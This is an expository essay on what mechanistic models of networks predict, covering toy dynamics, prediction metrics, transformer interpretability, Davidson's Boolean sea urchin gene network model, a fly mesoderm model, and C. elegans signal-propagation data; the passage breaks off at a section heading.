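# What a complete mechanistic account of a neural network would need to predict

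## What wiring, dynamics and prediction mean here

A mechanistic account of a system explains what the system does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how the parts act on one another. Biologists look for such accounts of cells and nervous systems. Researchers in a younger field, mechanistic interpretability, look for similar accounts of artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Genes that switch one another on and off, neurons that signal to one another, and artificial units that pass numbers along all form networks, so we can ask of each what a mechanistic account would let us predict.

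Philosophers of science have long argued over what makes an account mechanistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a loose, widely adopted definition, that a mechanism is a set of parts that act and interact in an organised way to produce a phenomenon. It also gives a stricter condition from the philosopher James Woodward, that a model must show how the output would change if someone changed a part or its input. Many good predictors fail that condition. A tide table, for example, gives the time of high water years ahead but contains nothing about the moon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow other philosophers in calling such models, which do not aim to capture what causes what, merely descriptive.

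### Wiring, parameters, state and dynamics

Wiring is the list of which units act directly on which others. In a drawing of the network, the wiring is the arrows without the numbers on them. Neuroscientists call the map of a nervous system's synapses its connectome, and they have had most of one for the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986.

Parameters are the numbers that go with the arrows and the units. Each connection has a sign (whether it pushes its target up or down) and a strength, and each unit has a time constant, which measures how quickly it responds when its input changes. State is the set of values the units have at one moment, such as concentrations of molecules in a gene network or voltages in a nervous system. Dynamics is the rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. Writing down that rule requires both the wiring and the parameters.

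A network of two units is enough to show why these need separate names. Let A and B change in steps according to

A(t+1) = −g B(t)

B(t+1) = g A(t)

A pushes B up, B pushes A down, and g is the strength of both connections. Start with A = 1 and B = 0, and run the rule for three values of g:

| Step | (A, B) with g = 0.5 | (A, B) with g = 1 | (A, B) with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
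| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−0.25, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.125) | (0, −1) | (0, −8) |
| 4 | (0.0625, 0) | (1, 0) | (16, 0) |

Every four steps, the state is multiplied by g⁴. With g = 0.5 the activity dies out, with g = 1 it repeats forever, and with g = 2 it grows without limit. The arrows and signs are the same in all three columns. The starting state also matters. If A and B both start at 0, they stay at 0 for any value of g.

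The diagram is still useful because its arrows and signs show that a push to A returns two steps later with its sign reversed, for any positive g, though they don't show whether the push fades or grows without limit.

Two studies of small gene networks suggest that how much a wiring diagram predicts depends on how detailed the prediction needs to be. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) modelled five variants of a pattern common in yeast, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. After testing the variants under steady and pulsed inputs, they concluded that structure does not determine function. In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) examined all 104 distinct ways of wiring three genes, treating each gene as either on or off. They looked at coarser properties than the exact pattern of expression, and found that the wiring affects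 how varied the lengths of a network's repeating cycles can be and how the possible starting states divide among its final patterns.

(The line between parameter and state also depends on the timescale. The strength of a synapse is close to constant over a second, and learning may change it over a day.)

### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose g = 1 and a modeller has recorded forty steps of A and B without knowing the rule. One candidate model is the pair of equations above. Another is a pair of unconnected clocks that each play back a stored cycle of four values.

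Both models reproduce the data they were built from. This is weak evidence for either, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any recording, including its noise. Modellers usually address this by holding out part of the recording, fitting the model to the rest, and testing whether it predicts the held-out part. That does not help here, because the clocks and the equations both predict the held-out steps perfectly.

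The equations and the clock for A make different predictions under a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to one part. If an experimenter holds B at zero, A drops to zero at the next step and stays there. The equations predict this, but the clock predicts that A will continue its usual cycle.

Behaviour in new conditions is harder still to predict. Suppose warming the circuit lowers g from 1 to 0.9. The real oscillation now fades, but a model with the right equations and g fixed at 1 predicts that it continues. Predicting the fading would require knowing how temperature affects the connections, which cannot be learned from the original recording.

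The gap between predicting held-out data and predicting perturbations also appears beyond toy examples. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues simulated two circuits of 500 spiking neurons, each with an upstream and a downstream area. Only one circuit had connections leading back from the downstream area, but the two behaved almost identically when undisturbed. The researchers then fitted two types of model to 1,000 trials from each circuit. In the generic models, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained models followed some biological rules, for instance that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, and that inhibitory neurons act only within their own area.

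On held-out trials from the circuit without feedback, the generic model had a slightly lower error than the constrained model (0.16 against 0.19). When the researchers stimulated the downstream area, the generic model's upstream error rose to 1.15, against 0.25 for the constrained model. The 1.15 has a wide margin (plus or minus 1.07), but the averages over all conditions were clearly different, at 1.19 and 0.26. Silencing the downstream area made the generic model's upstream area fire on every trial, although silencing cannot affect the upstream area in a circuit without feedback. The constrained model presumably benefits from having spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, as the simulated circuits do. Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from mice, which is stronger evidence.

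Neuroscientists who want to model a whole nervous system ask for all of this together. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) want a simulation of *C. elegans* that reproduces the worm's behaviour across conditions, stimuli and perturbations. Even then, they treat prediction as a first step, to check whether the model is wrong before anyone uses it to explain something.

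### Baselines, R² and the reproducibility ceiling

A prediction score means little until one knows what a trivial guess would have scored. The most common trivial guess is the average: predict the mean of the data every time. R² measures how far a model improves on it:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does only as well as always predicting the mean. If four measured responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their squared deviations from it add up to 20. A model that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its R² is 0.9. A model that predicts 7, 9, 11 and 13 gets the differences between responses exactly right but is 5 too high each time, so its squared errors add up to 100 and its R² is −4.

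So despite its name, R² can be negative, and it has no lower limit. The mean in the formula is the mean of the test data, and a model fitted to other data may predict the test data worse than that mean does. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, note that a negative score is often a sign of overfitting, where the model has learned the noise in its training data. Correlation, the other common score, ignores errors of offset and scale, so the model that was five too high has a correlation of 1 with the data.

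The mean is also an easy baseline to beat. For a signal that changes slowly, predicting that the next value will equal the present one is often much harder to beat. To test whether a wiring diagram improves a model's predictions, researchers can run the same model on shuffled wiring. If the score does not drop, the diagram contributed nothing. Researchers also shuffle the predictions to see what score chance would give, but with enough data even a tiny effect will beat that score.

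The reproducibility ceiling, which neuroscientists usually call the noise ceiling, is at the other end of the scale. An animal's neurons respond somewhat differently each time it is shown the same stimulus, and no model can predict the part of the response that does not repeat. If S is the variance of the repeatable signal, N the variance of the noise, and n the number of repeats averaged, the best possible R² is S / (S + N/n). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the ceiling as the best possible correlation, which is the square root of this R².

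If S and N both equal 1, the ceiling on R² for a single recording is 0.5, and a model that scores 0.4 reaches 80% of that ceiling. Averaging four repeats raises the ceiling to 0.8, so the same score reaches only 50% of it.

In this example, two single recordings correlate with each other at 0.5, but a model's prediction can correlate with a recording at up to about 0.71, because the prediction, unlike a second recording, need not contain noise. The corresponding ceiling on R² is 0.5. A model that correlates at 0.6 has therefore reached about 85% of the highest possible correlation. Mistaking 0.5 for the ceiling on correlation, which is easy to do, would put the model at 120%.

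The other mistake comes from pooling individuals. If animals really differ in how they respond, one common method counts those differences as noise. Maier and colleagues show that this sets the ceiling too low, which makes every model measured against it look better than it is. They found that the other standard methods can also set it too low, each under different conditions.

Artificial networks mostly don't have this problem. The same input produces the same internal numbers every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the ceiling is practically 1 and noise can't account for a shortfall in an explanation's score.

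### What a transformer is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts and that stay constant while the model runs. Large models have many billions of them. A transformer's activations, or state, are the numbers it computes from a particular text.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step (usually called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones. The dynamics are mainly the changes in these vectors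 from layer to layer, rather than changes over time.

Attention works through units called heads, and each layer has many of them. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these proportions to take a weighted average of information from those positions. If only two positions are available and their scores are 2 and 0, the proportions are about 0.88 and 0.12. The weights that produce the scores are constant, but the scores depend on the text, so how much one position influences another changes with every input.

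*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes a simple example, the induction head. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and copies it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor" after a second "Mrs".

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Language models generate all their text by repeating this loop.

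### What reverse engineering means

For Haspel and colleagues, reverse engineering a worm means finding out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, then assembling the results into a working simulation. With a transformer, that work is already done, because the weights give every unit's response exactly. A copy of the model will match the original under any perturbation and on any new text. But nobody would accept the copy as an explanation. Interpretability researchers want an account in terms that a person can reason with.

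Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. Decomposition is difficult because many individual neurons, the obvious choice of parts, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often look instead for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each candidate by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field also has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

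A correct description can also leave out most of the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analysis which finds that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may well identify a real causal pathway, but it doesn't show whether that pathway is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several working together. Researchers who isolate circuits for single tasks have had to devise measures to test this.

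Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Either is enough, so an engineer who can find and correct one false fact in a model meets the definition, but may be able to predict very little else about the model.

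## A gene network model that predicts sea urchin development

The cells of an embryo carry the same genes but become different by switching on different ones. To switch a gene on, or express it, a cell copies the gene into RNA and then usually builds a protein from the copy. Some of these proteins, called transcription factors, bind to DNA near other genes and turn those genes up or down. Others carry signals to neighbouring cells. The genes for transcription factors and signals therefore regulate one another, forming a gene regulatory network. Eric Davidson's laboratory at Caltech led the mapping of one such network in the purple sea urchin, and in 2012 it turned the map into a computer model of the embryo's first 30 hours.

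### How regulatory DNA combines inputs

Transcription factors control a gene by binding to its regulatory DNA. One of the best understood examples is the regulatory DNA of *endo16*, a sea urchin gene that is active in the midgut. *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* (Istrail and Peter, 2019) describes experiments on it. Experimenters attached the 2,300 DNA letters next to *endo16* to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to detect, and injected the resulting DNA into embryos. The reporter became active in the cells that form the gut. The experimenters then divided the 2,300 letters into seven modules, A to G, which together contain more than 30 binding sites for 13 transcription factors, and tested the modules alone and in combination.

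Modules A, B and G can each turn the gene on in the future gut. Modules E and F each keep it off in the embryo's outer layer, and C and D keep it off in the skeleton-forming cells only when both are present. These effects depend on one another. Joining A to B multiplies B's output by four. Without A, the repressive modules have no effect on B and G, so A must combine the other modules' contributions. A bound repressor keeps the gene off however many activators are also bound.

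This resembles the logic in a computer chip, where a switch is on if one input AND another are on and a third is NOT. Istrail and Peter also point out that the original model of *endo16* treated the repressors as on/off switches but used continuous quantities for the inputs that determine how active the gene is at each moment.

### Building the network

The network covers the endomesoderm, the part of the embryo that gives rise to the gut, the skeleton and several other cell types. About 50 genes for transcription factors and signalling molecules help determine which type a cell becomes. The researchers measured when and where each gene was on in normal embryos. They then blocked the genes one at a time, mainly with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that prevent a cell from making a particular protein, and measured how the activity of the others changed. If blocking either gene A or gene B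 alone greatly reduced the activity of gene C, they concluded that C needs both.

A knockdown of this kind can't show whether A acts on C directly or through some other gene, so for many of the connections the researchers also tested the regulatory DNA itself, as Davidson's laboratory had already done with *endo16*. *Estimating optimal sparseness of developmental gene networks using a semi-quantitative model* (Ichinose, Yada and Wada, 2017) later reused knockdown data from this work, covering 23 blocked genes and effects on 191 genes in total.

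Researchers inferred each arrow in the network from the effects of a perturbation, so they know whether it represents activation or repression, and often the logic by which it combines with other arrows. The worm's connectome came from anatomy and mostly lacks this information.

### From a diagram to a running model

Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned the diagram into a Boolean model, in which a gene is either on (1) or off (0). Each gene has one rule, which, like the DNA, is the same in every cell and at every hour. Only the inputs vary. Davidson (2011), in *More on Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks*, explained that he did not use differential equations, the usual choice for chemical systems, because they would need far too many parameters for a network of this size, and the boundaries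 between regions of the embryo are sharp anyway.

The rules include delays, because a cell needs time to build up enough of a transcription factor to affect the next gene. In 2003 Davidson and Hamid Bolouri had calculated this time from the rates at which sea urchin embryos make RNA and protein, and got about 3 hours at 15°C. The 2012 model uses 3 hours for almost every interaction. Davidson (2013), in *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, gives the general form of a rule:

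A(t) = 1 if B(t−3) = 1 AND C(t−3) = 1 AND NOT D(t−2) = 1; otherwise A(t) = 0

Suppose B comes on at hour 6, C at hour 8 and the repressor D at hour 15, and all three stay on. A comes on three hours after B and C are both on, at hour 11. D turns A off at hour 17, two hours after D comes on.

The model uses slightly different rules for signals between cells. Skeleton-forming cells make a protein called Delta, which activates a receptor called Notch on the cells they touch. A cell's Notch response is on if a neighbouring cell had *delta* on an hour earlier, and the gene *gcm* then comes on without further delay. For another signal, Wnt, the transcription factor TCF activates its targets if a neighbouring cell is making Wnt and represses them otherwise.

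The model divides the endomesoderm into four domains: skeleton-forming cells, other mesoderm, front gut and rear gut. For each hour, it applies every gene's rule in every domain, using the genes' earlier states and which domains are touching. The results become inputs for later hours. The model stops at hour 30, when gastrulation begins and the embryo starts to fold inwards.

A circuit of three genes from the mesoderm shows how the rules work together. Peter and Davidson (2017), in *Assessing regulatory information in developmental gene regulatory networks*, simulated small circuits from the network separately, and Istrail and Peter give the rules for this one, with every delay shortened to one hour:

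*gcm*(t) = Delta signal(t) OR [*gcm*(t−1) AND *six1/2*(t−1)]

*gatae*(t) = *gcm*(t−1)

*six1/2*(t) = *gatae*(t−1)

In the table, all three genes are off at the start, and a Delta signal lasts four hours. The last column uses the same rules and signal but doubles every delay to two hours.

| Hour | Delta signal | *gcm*, *gatae*, *six1/2* with 1-hour delays | *gcm*, *gatae*, *six1/2* with 2-hour delays |
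|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | on | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | on | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | on | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | off | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | off | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | off | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 8 | off | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one-hour delays, *gcm* and *six1/2* are both on by the time the signal ends, so they keep *gcm* on and the circuit continues without the signal. This is presumably the circuit's function, since the real signal lasts only a few hours and the cells have to remain mesoderm afterwards. With two-hour delays, the signal ends before *six1/2* comes on, so *gcm* switches off and the other two genes switch off after it.

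### How well the model predicted normal development

Davidson's 2013 slides compare the model's output with measurements from real embryos. Between 18 and 30 hours, the model gave the right pattern for 130 of 132 combinations of gene and domain. The Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review of the paper on a site for developmental biologists, describes the same result as 33 genes with two exceptions, which is consistent because 33 genes in four domains make 132 combinations. The model turned one gene on in a domain where the embryo keeps it off, and it left another, *wnt8*, on for too long. The reviewer thought these two genes probably have inputs in the embryo that nobody had yet found.

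Davidson also compared the patterns hour by hour. He reported "very few significant discrepancies" among 2,772 entries, each giving the state of one gene in one domain at one time. This is less precise than the first count because it depends on which discrepancies he considered significant.

The 2,772 entries are also far from independent tests, because a gene that is on at hour 20 will usually still be on at hour 21, and the laboratory measured where genes were on only every three hours. Ichinose and colleagues, who reused the expression data, note that "off" is more common than "on", so a model that always predicted "off" would be right more than half the time. But 130 out of 132 is much better than that. The model also computes each state from its own earlier output, so a mistake at hour 10 can cause errors in all the later states that depend on it.

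### What timing and logic add to wiring

Davidson then ran the model with a step time of 4 hours instead of 3, and reported that this "totally ruins" its accuracy. The Node's reviewer called the mismatch in timing catastrophic. This is partly because delays accumulate. A gene five steps down a chain turns on 15 hours after the first gene if each step takes 3 hours, and 20 hours after if each step takes 4. A late gene can also miss the signal it needs to combine with, as *six1/2* does in the table.

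Both runs used the same wiring, so the wiring alone can't have produced the successful one. The failure with a 4-hour step is also evidence for the model, because a model flexible enough to fit anything would have worked with that step too. The 3-hour step wasn't chosen to make the model fit, since it came from measured rates of synthesis nine years before the model appeared.

Coarser predictions depend less on the delays. *A Network Model For Sea Urchin Development*, a conference abstract about another Boolean model of Davidson's network, describes three cells that settle into the three expected fates even when the delays vary modestly. *Regulatory logic and pattern formation in the early sea urchin embryo* reports that a model of just eight genes produced the three bands of tissue, and that its structure was equivalent to the only two-node circuit that could produce them. It seems that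 the wiring and logic mostly determine which tissues form, but that predicting when each gene comes on also requires the delays.

How a gene combines its inputs matters as much as the delays. In the three-gene circuit, *gcm* stays on only if *gcm* AND *six1/2* were on an hour earlier. A Delta signal lasting one hour turns the three genes on one after another, for an hour each, and then all three stay off. If the AND is changed to OR, the same signal turns *gcm* on permanently, even though the arrows and their signs are unchanged.

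Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, tested how general this is by running every possible Boolean circuit of three genes. Each gene needs an output for each of the circuit's eight possible states, which makes 24 on/off choices and 2²⁴ circuits, or nearly 17 million. These circuits have only 104 distinct wirings. Payne and Wagner defined a function as one or more pairs of a starting state and the steady state it leads to. The most limited wiring, a simple feedback loop, could perform 12 different functions, depending on its logic. The median wiring could perform 994, and the fully connected one 28,990.

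Inferring the wiring from the function is not much easier, because for 77% of the functions, more than one wiring would work. It is easier when a circuit has to perform several functions, since the number of suitable wirings falls quickly as the number of required functions rises. Payne and Wagner's wirings leave out the signs of the arrows, and they acknowledge that including signs would narrow the range of functions that some wirings could perform. Ahnert and Fink studied the same 104 wirings, and their finding that wiring affects a circuit's overall repertoire of patterns is compatible with Payne and Wagner's results.

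### Three simulated perturbations

Peter and colleagues also changed the model in three ways and compared the results with experiments on real embryos.

They began by removing Delta from the skeleton-forming cells. In a real embryo, this stops the neighbouring cells from becoming mesoderm, and those cells fail to switch off their gut genes. The model reproduced both effects. It lost *gcm* and *gatae* expression in the mesoderm, and gut genes such as *foxa* stayed on there. The loss of *gcm* is close to automatic, because the rule for *gcm* already contains the Delta signal. The persistence of the gut genes is more informative because it depends on several rules together. The Node's reviewer was most interested in two effects that nobody had yet tested, on *genex* and on the Notch response. But the model defines the Notch response as the presence of Delta in a neighbouring cell, so removing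 Delta was bound to remove the response.

Another simulation turned on the gene *pmar1* in every cell, though normally only the future skeleton-forming cells express it. According to *From Genes to Gonads*, a review of sea urchin reproduction, Pmar1 represses the gene *hesC*, which otherwise represses the genes for making a skeleton. Expressing *pmar1* everywhere should therefore remove this block in every cell, and real embryos treated this way do turn entirely into mesenchyme, the loose type of cell that builds the skeleton. The model gave the same result.

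In the third experiment, in 1935, Sven Hörstadius moved the micromeres, the small cells that later form the skeleton, from the bottom of an embryo to the top, where a complete second gut grew. Andrew Ransick and Davidson repeated the transplant in 1993 and used molecular markers to show that the new tissue had the proper pattern. The modellers simulated the transplant by giving the cells at the top of the simulated embryo the maternal factors (molecules that the mother puts into the egg) that normally produce micromeres. Three rings of mesoderm and gut tissue then formed around these cells, with the right genes on in each ring.

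This is the best of the three tests. Nobody had written a rule for making a gut at the top of the embryo, and the pattern appeared because the ordinary rules ran in an unusual place. But the experimental results were all known before the modelling began, so a modeller who got a wrong answer could have noticed and looked for a missing connection.

### Is the network nearly sufficient?

Davidson claimed that the model confirmed the "explanatory near-sufficiency" of the network. The abstract of the 2012 paper makes the stronger claim that the network allows this part of development to be explained "solely in terms of genomic regulatory code".

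The modellers did supply by hand the maternal factors, the delays and the changing geometry of the embryo, meaning which domains touch at each hour. Ichinose and colleagues, who copied the model's starting conditions, list the maternal factors as β-catenin and a form of Otx until hour 6, *tbr* and *tel* until hour 9, and *ets1* until hour 10. Istrail and Peter describe the system as an automaton that needs no outside input once the maternal factors have started it. That is true of the genes in the model, but the cells' positions come from a fixed timetable. In a real embryo, cells divide and move partly because of the genes they express, and the model cannot represent this.

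Ichinose and colleagues tried to build a more self-contained version, in which the network itself produces the signals between domains. They still had to specify which domains were in contact. They also had to turn on *pmar1* by hand, because nothing in their network distinguished the micromeres from the other cells.

It is harder to tell how independent the test data were. The team built the network from normal expression patterns, knockdowns and DNA experiments, then tested the model mainly against normal expression patterns. They held out no genes or hours for testing. However, the rules came mostly from perturbing single genes, and 50 rules established separately might not have produced the right sequence when run together for 30 hours. The comparison shows that the rules are consistent with one another and that few essential ones are missing, but it gives much weaker evidence about how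 the model would do on new data.

The expression patterns alone could not have identified the right network. Ichinose and colleagues trained a different kind of model of 40 genes on the same time series and generated 1,000 different solutions at each setting of their method. The solutions reproduced the data well whether they used about 120 of the 1,560 possible connections or more than 400. Neuroscientists have had the same problem with neural circuits.

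When Ichinose and colleagues tested their networks on the knockdown data, accuracy was much lower, though still far better than chance. They attribute the drop to the data, which record only changes in a gene's activity, averaged over the whole embryo. That may be part of the reason, but we would also expect networks with wrong connections to do worse on knockdowns than on normal development. The main evidence for Davidson's wiring is therefore the perturbations he used to build it.

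The on/off description also can't show that a gene is twice as active as usual, or that a tissue has half its normal number of cells. In *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, a history of attempts to explain how embryos take shape, Deichmann (2023) considers Davidson's approach successful but counts the lack of quantities and of tissue mechanics among its shortcomings. The model predicts which cells will have gut genes on, but not the shape of the gut.

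A prediction that is correct at hour 30 could still be misleading about the larva. Davidson's 2011 slides show embryos in which his laboratory had blocked *pmar1*. At 30 hours they had no skeleton-forming cells in their central cavity, but by 72 hours they had recovered. They did not recover when the researchers also blocked a second gene, *blimp1*, removing a backup connection.

Davidson argued that the continuous, noisy activity of real genes hardly matters in this embryo, because each gene in a chain comes on long before the previous one has reached its full level. His simulations of a single cell, using sea urchin values, showed variation of less than 30%, and circuits of mutual repression and feedback reduce its effects further. This is a good defence of using on/off rules to predict which tissue a cell joins. It doesn't help with cell numbers or shapes, which he did not claim to predict.

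He also argued that the close fit leaves little room for other kinds of regulation in the early embryo, such as microRNAs (short RNAs that can block protein production), though he thought these might matter more later. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule based on a knockdown includes the effects of any steps between the two genes. If gene A turned on gene C with the help of a microRNA, the rule connecting them would work just as well. The experiments on regulatory DNA exclude this possibility for the connections they covered.

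Davidson saw the gaps as one of the model's advantages, since each discrepancy shows where to look for a missing input. He said biologists used to have a little causal knowledge and a lot of description, and that for this embryo the proportions were now reversed.

### Testing a similar model on new mutants

A model of fruit fly development had a harder test. *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification* (Mbodj, Gustafson and colleagues, 2016) models how the fly's mesoderm divides into heart, fat body and two kinds of muscle. The network has 48 components and 82 interactions. Some components can take more than two levels, and the model has no fixed delays. The researchers use it to find the stable states that each region can settle into, and they match these states to tissues.

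The model reproduces over twenty mutant genotypes from the literature, but Mbodj and colleagues adjusted the rules until every published mutant came out right, and they say this agreement was to be expected. They then simulated 338 single and double mutants, most of which nobody had fully examined in all four tissues. Finally, they bred flies with six of the genotypes and looked at a marker for each tissue.

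The predictions were mostly right. Removing either of two genes, *Medea* or *sloppy-paired*, damaged the heart, and removing both damaged it more. Less obviously, the model predicted that a fly with *sloppy-paired* and *Dorsocross* overactivated together would lose its gut muscle and fat body but keep its heart and body muscle, and the embryos matched. For some of the single mutants, however, the model allowed two outcomes for a tissue. When *sloppy-paired* was missing, for example, the body muscle could be either normal or defective. The researchers concluded which state was correct only after seeing that the muscle was largely normal, so the model had not predicted that result.

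The fly model was tested on a small sample of six genotypes, and the agreement was qualitative. But these were new experiments, unlike the sea urchin model's three perturbations. The fly model predicts less than the sea urchin model, however, since it gives the final tissues but not the hours at which genes come on.

Biologists have since done something similar for a single gene in the sea squirt *Ciona*. In *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos*, they derived an on/off rule for the gene *Nodal*, which is normally silent in 16-cell embryos. They then confirmed that the manipulations specified by each part of the rule turned *Nodal* on at that stage, in the cells the rule predicted.

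### Later evidence about the sea urchin network

Attempts to model Davidson's network quantitatively have been less successful. In a thesis, Kuehn built mathematical models loosely based on it, but the one closest to the proposed network could not reproduce the experimental data. Kuehn blamed a shortage of data, which fits Davidson's complaint about parameters. The failure also means that the success of the on/off model does not automatically carry over to a more detailed one.

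The network model is still incomplete. Zhang, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) used a version with 55 genes and 121 connections in *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning*, and they note that an unknown number of connections are missing. They trained a program on measurements of gene activity over time, without giving it any of the known connections. It found 62 of the 76 known connections that it could have found, and proposed 788 more. Most of the new ones may well be wrong, because a program that proposes so many will find a lot of the known ones partly by luck. But some have independent support. Three of the four new targets it proposed with most confidence for the transcription factor Alx1 have likely Alx1 binding sites nearby. A network can apparently predict nearly all the on/off patterns up to hour 30 without containing every connection, perhaps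 because some connections only matter when others fail, like the backup that rescues embryos without *pmar1*.

In *Feedback circuits are numerous in embryonic gene regulatory networks*, Massri, McDonald and colleagues (2023) compared the purple sea urchin with *Lytechinus variegatus*, a species that separated from it roughly 50 million years ago. The two networks appear almost identical, with the same transcription factors and signals, and blocking the same gene has similar effects in both. After correcting for the different temperatures at which the species grow, the researchers found that about a quarter of the 81 genes they examined switched on more than two hours apart, although they had expected the timing to match. Ten differed by more than four hours, and one by twelve. Some genes switched on before their supposed regulators in one species and after them in the other. When the researchers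 redrew both networks in order of first expression, they also found many feedback circuits that had not been recognised before.

If the two species had the same wiring, logic and starting conditions, and every step took the same time, their genes would turn on in the same order and at the same corrected hours. The timing differs, so at least one of these factors must differ too. A 3-hour step works for almost every interaction in the purple sea urchin, but nobody could have used the published wiring to predict when the same genes turn on in its relative.

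## How well the nematode's wiring diagram predicts its neural signals

Davidson's laboratory disturbed one gene at a time and used the results to work out the gene network's wiring diagram. Neuroscientists who study the roundworm *C. elegans* had their wiring diagram first, in 1986. Until the 2020s, nobody could stimulate neurons one by one throughout the worm's head and record which others responded. The diagram therefore couldn't have been adjusted to fit those responses, which makes them a fair test of how much it predicts.

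### The connectome and what it omits

A hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise the same ones in every animal. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them, made from electron microscope images of thin slices of worm, but it had a large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) write in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed without justification that some neurons were representative of others. Newer maps cover both sexes and include the muscles, but Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

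The map shows both chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter that acts on another, and gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between two neurons. More than 75% of the connections recur from animal to animal, according to *Neural Interactome*, which describes an interactive simulation of the worm's nervous system.

Anatomists can count the contacts between two neurons and measure the size of each contact, but they can't see how strong the connection is. Modellers commonly assume that bigger synapses are stronger, as in *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*.

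Whether a connection excites or inhibits its target is also uncertain. *Neural Interactome* uses the rule that neurons releasing the transmitter GABA inhibit their targets and neurons releasing glutamate or acetylcholine excite them. The rule fails for the neuron SAAD, which releases acetylcholine but inhibits the neuron OLL, because OLL has an unusual acetylcholine receptor. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with glutamate, but in practice excites it by releasing neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signalling molecules.

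The map also doesn't show timing, or the molecules that strengthen and weaken connections as the animal's state changes. Modellers can't fill in the timing from standard models of neurons, because those models describe cells that fire brief electrical spikes, while most worm neurons seem to vary their voltage smoothly.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons, which the wiring diagram does not show. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when their calcium rises, a sign of activity. Other coloured proteins let them identify each neuron. They held a worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second, and recorded the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds before stimulating another, mostly chosen at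 random. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

The recordings cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. The researchers measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times, and compared the responses with recordings made without stimulation. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as "functionally connected" to the first. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of these 1,310 pairs would be false positives. A separate test identified pairs with good evidence of no response. Many of the other 94% passed neither test, so the results don't establish whether those pairs are functionally connected.

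About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because inhibition shows up only in a neuron that is already active.

These measurements capture signal propagation, the combined effect of every path between two neurons. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the chance fell as the shortest wired path got longer. However, a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed good evidence of no response. The size, timing and even sign of a response could change from one trial to the next.

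The engineering slowed the worms, which crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that signals may travel differently in a healthy animal.

### Predicting the responses from anatomy

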